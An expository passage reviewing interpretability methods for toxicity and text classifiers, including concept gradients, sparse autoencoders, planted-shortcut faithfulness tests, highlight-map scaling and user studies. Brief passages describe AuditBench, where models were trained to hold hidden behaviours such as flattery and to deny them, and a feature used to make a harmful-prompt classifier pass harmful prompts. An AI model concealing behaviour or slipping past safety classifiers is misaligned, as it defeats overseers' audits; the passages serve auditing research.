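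The agreement goes no further. On anger, the Civil Comments classifier did almost as badly as TweetEval on the labelled sentences, yet its concept strength was about an eighth as large. On all four emotions, it also had higher false sufficiency than the Jigsaw classifier but lower concept strength. A developer choosing between these two by concept strength alone would have chosen the wrong one. The study warns that the scores are useful only for comparing classifiers, and that finding no false relationship does not show that a classifier has none.

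### Concept gradients

A concept activation vector assumes that one straight direction captures the concept. Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Interpretability for Toxicity Detection*, drop this assumption by using concept gradients, a method that Bai and colleagues proposed in 2023. They train a second network, *g*, to detect the concept, starting from the toxicity classifier's own weights. A small step of size ε along the gradient of *g* raises *g* by ε|∇g|² and the logit by ε(∇g · ∇z). Dividing one by the other gives the change in the logit per unit of the concept:

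concept gradient = (∇g · ∇z) / |∇g|²

The direction of ∇g can differ from text to text, so the concept no longer has to lie along a single line.

Garg and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 36,000 comments from Civil Comments and used the data set's toxicity subtypes as concepts: obscene, threat, sexually explicit, insult and identity attack. A second RoBERTa network detected these subtypes with 89.6% accuracy, compared with 81.8% for a linear model, which supports the case for curved concepts. On comments the classifier labeled correctly, both methods gave the expected signs. For example, the concept gradient for "insult" averaged 0.091 on toxic comments and −0.116 on harmless ones.

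On harmless comments that the classifier wrongly labeled toxic, concept gradients stayed negative for all five subtypes, while concept activation vectors turned positive for "obscene" and "sexually explicit". Garg and colleagues consider the positive signs counterintuitive and suspect that the linear assumption caused them. But if the classifier labeled these comments toxic because they looked obscene, a positive sign for "obscene" is correct. Nobody knows independently what the classifier used on these comments, so the comparison doesn't show which method is more accurate.

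The researchers also tried to reduce the classifier's dependence on explicit words. They used a language model to write 1,000 toxic sentences that avoided a list of words linked to errors, and added these to a smaller training set of 4,000 comments. On 200 comments from another source, errors rose from 18 to 24, and all six extra errors were harmless comments flagged as toxic. The added sentences taught the classifier that text without the listed words can be toxic, but gave it no examples of harmless text containing those words.

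### Concepts that nobody has to name in advance

All these concept methods need someone to think of the concept and supply examples or labels, so a developer who doesn't suspect that apologies affect the classifier will not build an apology vector. Work from 2026 aims to find the concepts automatically and name them afterwards.

Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, build concepts into the classifier, so every prediction passes through a layer of learned concept values. This reduced accuracy only slightly on Civil Comments. Switching off the concepts that most supported a correct "toxic" prediction lowered that prediction's probability by 0.347 on average, compared with 0.003 for the same number of randomly chosen concepts. The classifier clearly uses these concepts, though a language model gave some of them vague or misleading names.

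The researchers then trained a small set of dials on the concepts to make the classifier less sensitive to identity terms. The average change in the logit when one identity term replaced another fell from 0.45 to 0.24, so about half of the sensitivity remained. The classifier also became worse at recognising toxic comments that mention a group.

Sparse autoencoders, which can be added to an existing classifier, are networks that rewrite each internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The dictionary in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) has 6,144 features, only eight of which are active for any token. The paper's tool ranks features by how often the classifier errs on texts that activate them, which could reveal an unsuspected cue. In a pilot with five PhD students, however, some features had no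 clear meaning.

*AudioSAE* (2026) describes an earlier success: Bricken and colleagues found a feature that a harmful-prompt classifier relied on, and could use it to make the classifier label harmful prompts as harmless. The paper also reports mixed results elsewhere, with some studies finding no advantage over simple linear classifiers.

Concept-level features can be redundant too. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed selected features of an image classifier one at a time, and the predicted class never changed, so none of them was necessary by itself. The features an autoencoder finds also depend on the texts used to train it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a refusal feature that researchers found in chat-formatted text but that did not carry over when they gave the same model ordinary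 web text.

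## Testing the scores with planted shortcuts

Four common methods disagreed about how much the word "eastwood" mattered to one BERT classifier's prediction for a film review. The L2 norm of the gradient ranked it as the most important word in the review, LIME and gradient × input gave it the lowest score, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. Bastings and colleagues, who give this example, note that a developer who suspects the classifier of relying on names would not know whether the example supports the suspicion.

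Choosing between the maps requires knowing what the classifier uses, which nobody knows in advance for an ordinary classifier. Researchers have therefore trained classifiers on data with a planted shortcut, an artificial cue that they can check the classifier relies on. They then looked at which methods give that cue a high score.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities of explanations that researchers often conflate. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing.

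In the severe chatbot reply with both apologies, readers asked to mark the words that make it harmful would mark the instructions and skip the apologies. A highlight map of the instructions alone would match their markings perfectly. It would be faithful to classifier B, but it would leave out the two phrases that lower A's logit by 4. The readers' markings are the same whichever classifier is being explained, so agreement with them cannot show whether a map is faithful.

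Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human ratings or labels. Anyone who could judge whether an explanation is right about a model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Labels also favour explanations in which the model does what people think it should do, so they are the wrong standard when the model has made a mistake.

Showing that people make better decisions with the explanations doesn't prove that the explanations reflect the model's reasoning either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though none of the highlights had anything to do with the model's reasoning.

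Researchers still test explanations against human markings. *LIME-LLM* (2026) ranks methods by how well their scores match the words that people marked as reasons for a label. *DMDIntel* (2026) uses GPT-4.1 instead of people to rank up to 20 words in each text by their importance to the label. It treats this ranking as ground truth, including for hateful texts. GPT-4.1 bases its ranking on the text and its label, not on the workings of the model under study, so this test also measures plausibility.

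*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses deletion instead. It removes the highest-scoring tokens and measures how far the output falls, then keeps only those tokens and measures how much of the output remains. These tests do depend on the model, so they concern faithfulness. But they share the redundancy problem of deletion scores. For A's reply with both apologies, highlighting "I'm sorry" would not improve a map's result on the first test.

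Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no method will ever be strictly faithful, since every explanation simplifies. They call for a graded measure of how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs. Researchers can use planted shortcuts to measure faithfulness numerically.

### Planting a shortcut in Wikipedia comments

Bastings and colleagues worked with Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic, and with two sets of film reviews. Their procedure has five steps:

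1. Choose a type of shortcut and invent tokens for it that occur nowhere in the data, such as #0 and #1.
2. Insert these tokens at random places in copies of randomly chosen texts, and set each copy's label by the shortcut, whatever the text says. This makes the data set 20% larger.
3. Train one classifier on the enlarged data and another of the same design on the original data.
4. Test both on new texts that all contain the shortcut.
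5. Score the tokens of these texts with each method and see whether the shortcut comes out on top.

The researchers used three types of shortcut. In the single-token type, a comment containing #1 is labelled toxic and one containing #0 is labelled non-toxic. In the token-in-context type, #0 and #1 determine the label only if a third invented token is also in the comment. In the ordered-pair type, both tokens are present and the first one determines the label. For the two more complex types, the researchers also put single invented tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that the tokens were not always informative.

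In step 4, the classifiers trained on the enlarged data were right on more than 99.9% of the test texts on average, while those trained on the original data were right on 50%, which is chance. Nothing else in these texts predicts the label, so the successful classifiers must be using the shortcut. Their accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points on average, so a standard accuracy test would not have exposed the problem.

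If the shortcut has *k* tokens, the main measure, precision, is the share of the *k* highest-scoring tokens that belong to it, averaged over the test texts. The table gives the results for the Wikipedia comments. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a text one token at a time.

| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: pair | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
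| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Gradient × input | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero reference | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients, mask token (BERT) or unknown-word token (LSTM) as reference | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
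| LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

(The gradients here are those of the logit, and LIME replaces deleted words with the unknown-word token.)

On BERT, the L2 norm of the gradients identifies the shortcut almost perfectly, while the mean of the same gradients ranks it first less than half the time. The way each token's 768 gradient values are combined into one score therefore matters as much as the choice of method. For integrated gradients, the reference input matters too. Changing it from zeros to the mask token raises precision on single tokens from 0.41 to 0.70 but doesn't improve precision on pairs. With padding as the reference, precision on pairs falls to 0.18.

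LIME is excellent at finding single-token shortcuts but weaker when the shortcut has two tokens. For the token-in-context shortcut, a reader would have to go through about 77 words of LIME's ranking, on average, to find both tokens. With the L2 norm, two words are enough. A developer looking at LIME's map would probably notice one of the tokens but not learn that it works only in combination with the other.

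Redundancy between the shortcut and the rest of the comment is unlikely to be the main reason for this, because Bastings and colleagues got very similar results when they always chose the shortcut that contradicted the comment's original label. Without that restriction, a shortcut for "non-toxic" often agrees with the rest of the comment, since most Wikipedia comments are harmless, and removing it may change little.

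On the LSTM the order of the methods nearly reverses. Integrated gradients with the all-zero reference are best, and the L2 norm falls to between 0.37 and 0.56. (The fall is less dramatic than it looks for single tokens. The shortcut's average rank was 2, so it usually just missed the top.)

No method performs best in every case because each method's performance depends on how the classifier combines its inputs. Bastings and colleagues suspect that gradients are less noisy in BERT because of its residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged. Gradient × input fails on BERT, probably because of the rescaling in LayerNorm, which a standard LSTM lacks. LIME fits a formula that adds up separate contributions, so it describes a one-token rule better than a rule that needs two tokens. These figures come from one training run per classifier, so small differences between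 methods may be due to chance.

Bastings and colleagues advise practitioners to plant the type of shortcut they are worried about in their own data, and then to use whichever method finds it. For BERT and simple combinations of tokens, they recommend the L2 norm.

 

That recommendation does not extend to classifier A. Deleting any one token breaks the rule in all three planted shortcuts, but either of A's apologies is enough by itself. The L2 norm is therefore zero for both apologies, so a method that scores 0.99 in the table can still miss them both.

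### Cues nobody suspects and cues the model ignores

Precision on planted shortcuts also can't measure false alarms, because every test text contains a cue that the classifier uses. A method that highlighted any strange-looking token, whether or not the classifier used it, would get a perfect score.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested for this, though with images, in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Their networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays, and identified dog breeds. The researchers planted one of three cues in the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on a cue if adding it to images from other classes switched more than 85% of the predictions to that class. To count as normal, a network had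 to stay below 10% for every cue.

They then compared highlight maps using a measure of visual similarity, on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high:

- **Known cue:** how closely the relying network's map of an image with the cue resembles an ideal map that marks only the cue. High is good.
- **Unknown cue:** how closely the relying network's map resembles the normal network's map when the image does not contain the cue. High is bad, because nothing in the map would alert a developer who doesn't know what to look for.
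- **False alarm:** how closely the two networks' maps resemble each other when the image does contain the cue. High is bad, because the normal network ignores it.

These results are for the hand X-rays. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, and guided backpropagation discards negative gradients on the way back through the network.

| Method | Known: tag | Known: blur | Unknown: tag | Unknown: blur | False alarm: tag | False alarm: blur |
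|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

All four methods mark the tag reasonably well when the image contains it and the network relies on it. None of them marks the blur, which has no clear outline. Results for knees and dogs follow the same pattern, with 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag and 0.13 to 0.35 for the blur.

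The false alarms are most striking for the dogs, where the maps marked the tag about as strongly whether or not the network used it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the ideal map of the tag and found similarities of 0.73 to 0.81 for the normal networks and 0.71 to 0.88 for the networks that relied on the tag.

The evidence on unknown cues is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal such cues, but most of the similarity values for the tag are below 0.4, which is weak on their own scale, so the two networks' maps did differ. Without knowing how much the maps of two normal networks differ, we can't tell whether this difference was related to the tag.

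Concept activation vectors did somewhat better. When the researchers tested for the planted cues, the vectors revealed the tag and the stripes but not the blur, and they raised fewer false alarms. If nobody tested for the planted cue, the scores of the other concepts did not reveal it. A method that finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples.

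Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Normal, no warning | Normal, warned | Relying on a cue, no warning | Relying on a cue, warned |
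|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Explanations made people more cautious about the faulty classifier, lowering its median rating from 4 to 3, but without a warning no group rejected it. The influential training images lowered the rating of the normal classifier just as much, so they didn't help people tell the two apart. Only participants who had both a warning and the concept scores rated the faulty classifier below the midpoint. The median stayed at 3 for people with highlight maps, even after a warning.

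If a method misses a cue that nobody suspected, the toxicity classifier goes on passing harmful replies that apologise, and no one investigates. Developers may waste effort correcting a fault that doesn't exist, or believe that a successful correction has failed, if a method marks a cue that the classifier doesn't use.

More recent work on images suggests that false alarms are common. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of a dataset. In the first, 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images had a translucent watermark over part of the picture. In the second, half of the images of each animal had the watermark, so it carried no information. The third had no watermarks. Networks trained on the first version clearly used the watermark. Their score for ranking dogs above cats, where 0.5 is guessing, fell from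 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative.

Five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, whichever data the network was trained on. Whether the watermark was present in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in its importance, while whether it had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3%. Clark and colleagues attribute the high scores to bright pixels and sharp edges, which stand out in an image regardless of what a network has learned.

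Not all of the importance assigned to an uninformative watermark is an error, because a network may need to process the watermark to recognize the animal underneath. Clark and colleagues also dropped the sign of the scores. Still, a developer could not have used these maps to find out which networks had learned the shortcut. Words have no brightness, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for text. But gradient × input and integrated gradients multiply by a token's vector, so a token with large numbers in its vector could get a high score for a similar reason.

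### Information in the maps that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that Adebayo and colleagues used a poor measure. In their own test with simple shapes, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for a known cue and ideal maps scored 1.000, so the measure barely distinguished the two. Adebayo and colleagues report similarities close to zero for random images, so the problem evidently depends on the set-up. The similarity scores also have different units for different kinds of explanation, so they can't be compared directly across kinds.

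Cardozo and colleagues replace the human observer with a second classifier, the detector, and proceed as follows:

1. Train 100 networks that rely on a planted cue and 100 that don't.
2. Produce explanations from 70 networks of each kind, and train the detector to tell from an explanation which kind of network it came from.
3. Test the detector on explanations from the remaining 60 networks.

The detector's accuracy is called the Explainer Divergence Score, and a score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. With maps from integrated gradients, the detector scored between 0.72 and 0.83 on one set of simple shapes and between 0.99 and 1.00 on another. On the second set, it was at least 98% accurate even for images that neither contained the cue nor belonged to its associated class, although people would see nothing unusual in the maps for those images.

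So the maps can contain evidence of a hidden cue that a person misses, contrary to the claim that the information isn't there. But this doesn't give developers a way to find unknown cues, because Cardozo and colleagues trained a separate detector for each planted cue, on dozens of networks that they knew relied on it. A developer who doesn't suspect that a classifier relies on "I'm sorry" can't build that training set.

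### From artificial tokens to language models

Planted cues are simpler than real ones. The token #1 has no prior meaning and always determines the label, whereas "gay" has a meaning, occurs in both toxic and harmless comments, and sometimes matters to the correct label. The models are also old and small. The version of BERT that Bastings and colleagues used has 109 million weights.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, came closer to real conditions. They prompted GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to classify film reviews, and used actors' names as cues. One name appeared in positive training reviews and another in negative ones, in about 0.3% of the reviews altogether. This lowered accuracy by 33 points on test reviews where the name contradicted the sentiment. Accuracy still fell by 4 points when each name was in only 0.1% of the training data and 20% of its appearances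 were in reviews of the opposite sentiment.

Eshuijs and colleagues then compared the score of the planted name with the score of a random name in the same review, which tests for false alarms as well as misses. LIME separated the two kinds of name better than integrated gradients did. It did about as well as a new method, head-based token attribution, which finds the parts of the attention mechanism that change the logit most and traces their effect back to individual tokens. The new method gave a wider gap between the scores, which makes it easier to set a cut-off, and needed one run of the model instead of LIME's 3,000. Its weakness is that a model may gather information from a whole sentence at the full stop, and the method would then give the full stop the high score.

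They did not test the L2 norm, which was the best method on BERT. Arras et al. and Wang et al. got conflicting results for it on newer models.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted whole behaviours in much larger models. In *AuditBench*, they trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and to avoid admitting it. An AI agent that didn't know which behaviour to look for then investigated each model and made ten guesses. When it could only chat with the model, it succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts.

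Tools that read or alter the model's internal vectors helped only in some cases. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned it from example conversations. The best tool overall, at 58.0%, used another model to write a wide range of opening texts for the suspect model to continue, and did not use the suspect model's internals. A tool's success therefore depends partly on how the researchers planted the behaviour, which is a reason for caution about every result in this section.

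In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched ordinary conversations for unexpected behaviour instead of planting shortcuts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma model misstated the range of a short program's output in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the program's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30 attempts.

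They then gave an AI agent the conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Three tools for reading a model's internal vectors, all of which had helped with planted behaviours, did not improve the agent's predictions. The test excluded tools that change the text, such as occlusion or LIME, because the agent could use them to run the experiment instead of predicting its result. It also did not include gradient scores. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For one tool, only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour included an explicit statement that the feature caused it.

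## How the scores are drawn and how people read them

Tests with planted shortcuts evaluate the scores that a method produces, but most people who use an explanation see coloured text instead. The software's rules for turning scores into shades can make a spurious word easy or hard to notice without changing its score.

### From a number to a colour

The SHAP software library, which draws Shapley values, marks a piece of text red if it pushes the output up and blue if it pushes the output down. Red words therefore count towards "toxic" when the output is the logit for "toxic", and towards "non-toxic" when it is the logit for "non-toxic". *Beyond Accuracy* (Dhara and Sheth, 2026) lists the scores of words in a harmless news comment, and "war" has the second highest. These scores are for the "non-toxic" class, so "war" pushed the classifier towards "non-toxic", but a reader who assumed the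 scores were for "toxic", as is usual, would conclude the opposite.

Some maps discard the sign of each score, as gradient norms do. *Tutorial NLP Demonstration*, a notebook for the Quantus toolkit, takes the absolute value of each score and divides it by the largest absolute value in the same text. Other maps show only the evidence for "toxic", so an apology that lowers the logit appears to have no effect.

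How the software scales the scores matters just as much. Suppose a classifier gives the harmless comment "My gay neighbour thinks the referee was hopeless" a logit of 0.2 and so flags it. "Gay" has a deletion score of 0.6, "hopeless" has 0.3, and the other words score zero. The highest score in the collection is 6, for an insult in another comment. If the software divides by the largest score in the same text, "gay" gets 1, the darkest red. If it divides by the largest score in the collection, "gay" gets 0.1, which is nearly white, even though deleting the word would lower the logit to −0.4 and the comment would no longer be flagged.

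Some tools and studies scale scores separately for each text, while others use one scale for all texts. *IMDB TorchText Interpret*, a tutorial for the explanation library Captum, divides each score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores in that text. This makes colours depend on length, so each word gets 0.5 in a text of four equally important words but 0.2 in a text of 25. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) divides all its Shapley values by 0.405, the largest in its data. SHAP's text plot has optional settings for the limits of the scale.

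Scaling each text separately is especially misleading when the maps come from two classifiers. Suppose a developer retrains the classifier to ignore "gay". The retraining fails but happens to raise the score of "hopeless" from 0.3 to 1.5.

| Word | Classifier | Score | Divided by the text's largest score | Divided by 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "gay" | comparison | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| "hopeless" | comparison | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
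| "gay" | retrained | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| "hopeless" | retrained | 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

When each classifier's scores are scaled separately, "gay" fades from 1 to 0.4, as if the retraining had worked. On a shared scale, its colour correctly stays the same. Anyone comparing highlighted texts from two classifiers, as Cheng and colleagues do, therefore needs to use one scale for both.

A shared colour scale can also mislead if one classifier's logits are smaller overall. Dividing classifier A's formula by 4 gives 1.5d − (s + c − sc). In a severe reply with one apology, the apology's deletion score shrinks from −4 to −1 and its colour fades, but the new classifier passes exactly the same harmful replies as A because dividing by 4 never changes a logit's sign. It helps to check how widely each classifier's logits vary over the same texts before comparing colours.

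Many maps also leave low scores uncoloured. With a cut-off of 0.15 on the shared scale above, "gay" would be uncoloured in both maps, and a reader could not tell from them that either classifier used it.

The last choice is how much text to colour as one unit. A tokenizer might split "I'm sorry" into four pieces with scores of −0.1, 0, −0.1 and −1.8. Their sum is −2 and their average is −0.5. For a given total, averaging makes a phrase paler the more pieces it has. Summing lets opposite scores cancel, so a passage with an insult scored at 3 and an apology scored at −3 appears white. SHAP joins some neighbouring tokens into chunks and shows a chunk's total when the user clicks on it. Its documentation describes the bar chart above the text as much more quantitative than the colouring.

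### Word lists and clusters of maps

A single map may be unrepresentative, and reading thousands is impractical. The simplest summary is a list of words ranked by average score, such as the one Kennedy and colleagues made for Gab posts and later used to compare classifiers before and after retraining. But an average can hide variation in a word's effect. If "gay" adds 2 to the logit in half of the comments and subtracts 2 in the other half, its average score is zero.

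Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, group whole maps instead. They score a BERT classifier's tokens by the L2 norm of the gradient and turn each map into a list with one entry for every token in BERT's vocabulary. They keep the scores of the text's five highest-scoring tokens and set all other entries to zero. Because raw scores are not comparable across texts, they scale the lists to the same overall magnitude, then cluster similar lists with a standard algorithm. Each cluster contains texts that the classifier judged by similar words.

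Clustering can reveal a cue that nobody suspected. When Ebert and colleagues clustered 2,500 film reviews that BERT had classified as negative, the top terms of one cluster were almost all numbers. In that cluster, 98% of the reviews included the writer's rating, such as "3 out of 10", which reveals the label. The cluster contained half of all the reviews with such ratings. The rest were scattered, mostly because their five highest-scoring tokens included few or no digits.

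On Wikipedia comments, the method found a cluster of harmless, software-generated texts that all began with "redirect talk:". These made up more than 1% of the test set, and the classifier apparently used the template as strong evidence of harmlessness. Ebert and colleagues also clustered the 487 test comments that mention "gay" and found groups of non-toxic comments in which words such as "homosexual" and "LGBT" scored highly too. The classifier already handled discussions of sexuality well, so they advise developers who want to add harmless examples of "gay" to choose other contexts.

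Ebert and colleagues checked a ranked list against the classifier's behaviour by inserting words at random places in 10,000 non-toxic comments. The ten words with the highest average scores in toxic training comments raised the probability of "toxic" by 0.41 on average. Ten words chosen by their correlation with the toxic label raised it by 0.31, and a standard list of 13 identity terms raised it by only 0.06. They conclude that the classifier does not seem sensitive to the identity terms. But a rise from 0.01 to 0.07, for example, is a change of 2 in the logit, and the same change would be enough to get a borderline comment flagged. One of the 13 terms can also have a larger effect than the average, and the same classifier gave "This is disrespectful to gay and all other people" a probability of 0.85.

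The clusters don't reflect word order. An apology followed by dangerous instructions produces the same list as the instructions followed by the apology, if the scores are the same.

### Toxic-BERT and Debiased-BERT

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, summarised a classifier's internal features rather than its highlight maps. Each of the 768 numbers in BERT's final vector *h* is an internal feature, and there are too many to inspect. Wong and colleagues kept the rest of the network as it was and trained a new final layer that uses only a few of them. They did this by minimising

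prediction error + λ × [ (1 − α)/2 × Σ βⱼ² + α × Σ |βⱼ| ]

where βⱼ is the weight of feature *j*, λ is the strength of the penalty and α sets the balance between its two parts. The penalty on absolute values makes many weights exactly zero. Wong and colleagues tried a range of penalties and chose the layer with the fewest features whose accuracy on held-out data was within 5% of the best.

They applied this to two public classifiers. Toxic-BERT was known to treat identity terms as evidence of toxicity, and Debiased-BERT had been trained to reduce that bias. Half of the test comments were toxic, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

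| Classifier | Final layer | Accuracy, all features | Accuracy, five features with the largest weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic-BERT | standard | 83.3% | 55.4% |
| Toxic-BERT | sparse | 82.5% | 82.3% |
| Debiased-BERT | standard | 91.6% | 50.0% |
| Debiased-BERT | sparse | 87.6% | 78.6% |

The top five features of the standard layer are nearly useless by themselves, so a picture of them would reveal little about how the classifier decides. With the sparse layer, the top five features account for most of the classifier's decisions. However, the sparse layer makes a slightly different classifier, so a finding about it may not apply to the original.

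To show what an internal feature responds to, Wong and colleagues turned it into a word cloud:

1. Run LIME on every sentence in the validation set, with the value of the feature in place of the classifier's output.
2. Average each word's LIME score over all the sentences that contain it.
3. Draw the 30 words with the highest averages, with higher-scoring words in larger type.

In Toxic-BERT with the sparse layer, words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities made up 27% of the word clouds for features that detect toxicity. With the standard layer, they made up only 7.5% of the words for the ten features with the largest weights, although people already knew this classifier was biased.

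In Debiased-BERT, identity words were much less prominent as evidence of toxicity. But they made up 43% of the clouds for features that detect *non-toxicity*. The debiasing had not made the classifier ignore these words. It had at least partly reversed their effect, so that naming a group could now help an abusive comment pass. (The 27% and 43% are shares of the words shown in different clouds, so they do not measure whether the dependence became stronger or weaker.)

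Wong and colleagues tested this by adding "christianity" to the end of toxic sentences that the sparse version of Debiased-BERT had classified correctly. The prediction changed to non-toxic in 74.4% of them. The standard version predicted non-toxic for 62.2% of the same sentences, so the sparse layer did not create the problem. The three examples they print were all borderline, with scores falling from 0.52 to 0.49, from 0.52 to 0.48 and from 0.51 to 0.45. The logit changed by only 0.12 to 0.24 in these examples, which would be almost invisible on a map scaled to strong insults. Wong and colleagues do not report the effect of adding a neutral word, so some of the changes may be due to the odd ending rather than the word's meaning.

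A map that colours only evidence for "toxic" would not have shown this reversal. "Christianity" would be blank, as it would be for a classifier that did not use the word. A map with two colours could have shown the reversal. A map of absolute values could have shown that the word had an effect, but not in which direction.

### How readers interpret the colours

Even an accurate, well-scaled map can mislead if people misread it. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 people 150 short English reviews each, with words in various shades of red. Participants rated how important one word in each review had been to the model, from 1 to 7. The researchers had assigned the shades at random, so only a word's colour indicated its importance.

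Colour had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, but word length and meaning also affected them. Ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. The researchers suspect that they rose at first because longer words have a larger coloured area. Participants also gave higher ratings to words with strongly positive or negative meanings, and some of their comments suggest that they mixed their own opinion of a word's importance with its importance to the model. If this carries over to toxicity, readers will overestimate a classifier's use of "idiot" and underestimate its use of a full stop.

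Schuff and colleagues repeated the study twice, once with 25 German speakers who were told that the model was checking facts, and once with 60 people who saw real integrated-gradients scores for English reviews. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies. A word's position in the sentence affected them only in the German study, so the evidence for that effect is weaker.

In both English studies, ratings also depended on how a word's colour ranked among the others in its sentence. One participant gave "Best" a 2 because other words were darker. Readers therefore partly rescale each text themselves, even if the software uses the same scale for every text. Some also seemed to treat very pale words as uncoloured, in effect applying an unintended cut-off.

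Replacing the colours with bars above the words removed the effect of word length, because every word had the same space for its bar, but the effect of rank remained. Adjusting the colours to compensate for expected misreadings removed the tendency for ratings to rise over the course of the experiment, but created a new word-length effect.

Neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems. Jacovi and colleagues ran a similar study with 100 people and sentences from Wikipedia. When the scores were random, a dark "New" could make "York" seem more important, because the two words form a phrase. An unrelated dark neighbour made a word seem less important. With real Shapley values the pattern was different, but neighbours still had an effect. Jacovi and colleagues question whether software should keep colouring single words. Giving a cue like "I'm sorry" a single score would avoid the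 problem within that phrase.

### Do highlights help people judge toxicity?

*Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020) describes an experiment with 588 people on Wikipedia comments. First, 108 of them rated 96 comments, with 54 people rating each one. The other 480 then each saw 48 of the comments and guessed what share of the raters had found each one toxic: under 25%, 25–50%, 50–75% or over 75%. They earned a bonus for each correct guess.

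The researchers chose many comments that their model had misjudged, because they wanted to know whether explanations help people overrule a model when it is wrong. The model picked the right quarter for only 37.5% of the comments, and participants knew that it was not entirely reliable. Its highlights were a single shade of red, with no colour for non-toxic evidence. One part of the model selected the highlighted words and another part made the prediction from them alone, so the highlights showed what the prediction was based on.

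| What participants saw (80 people each) | Accuracy | Agreement with the model | Toxic comments missed | Harmless comments called toxic | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |

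No form of help made people significantly more or less accurate. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five points, so it could have missed a smaller one. Seeing the prediction made people agree with the model more, whether it was right or wrong, and adding highlights did not change that. The highlights saved time, cancelling the delay the prediction caused.

When people saw highlights without a prediction, they missed more toxic comments but wrongly judged fewer harmless ones toxic. Carton and colleagues think people concentrated on the words highlighted in red and paid less attention to the rest. The model usually highlighted nothing when it classified a comment as harmless, and participants were less inclined to question a text without highlights than one with them.

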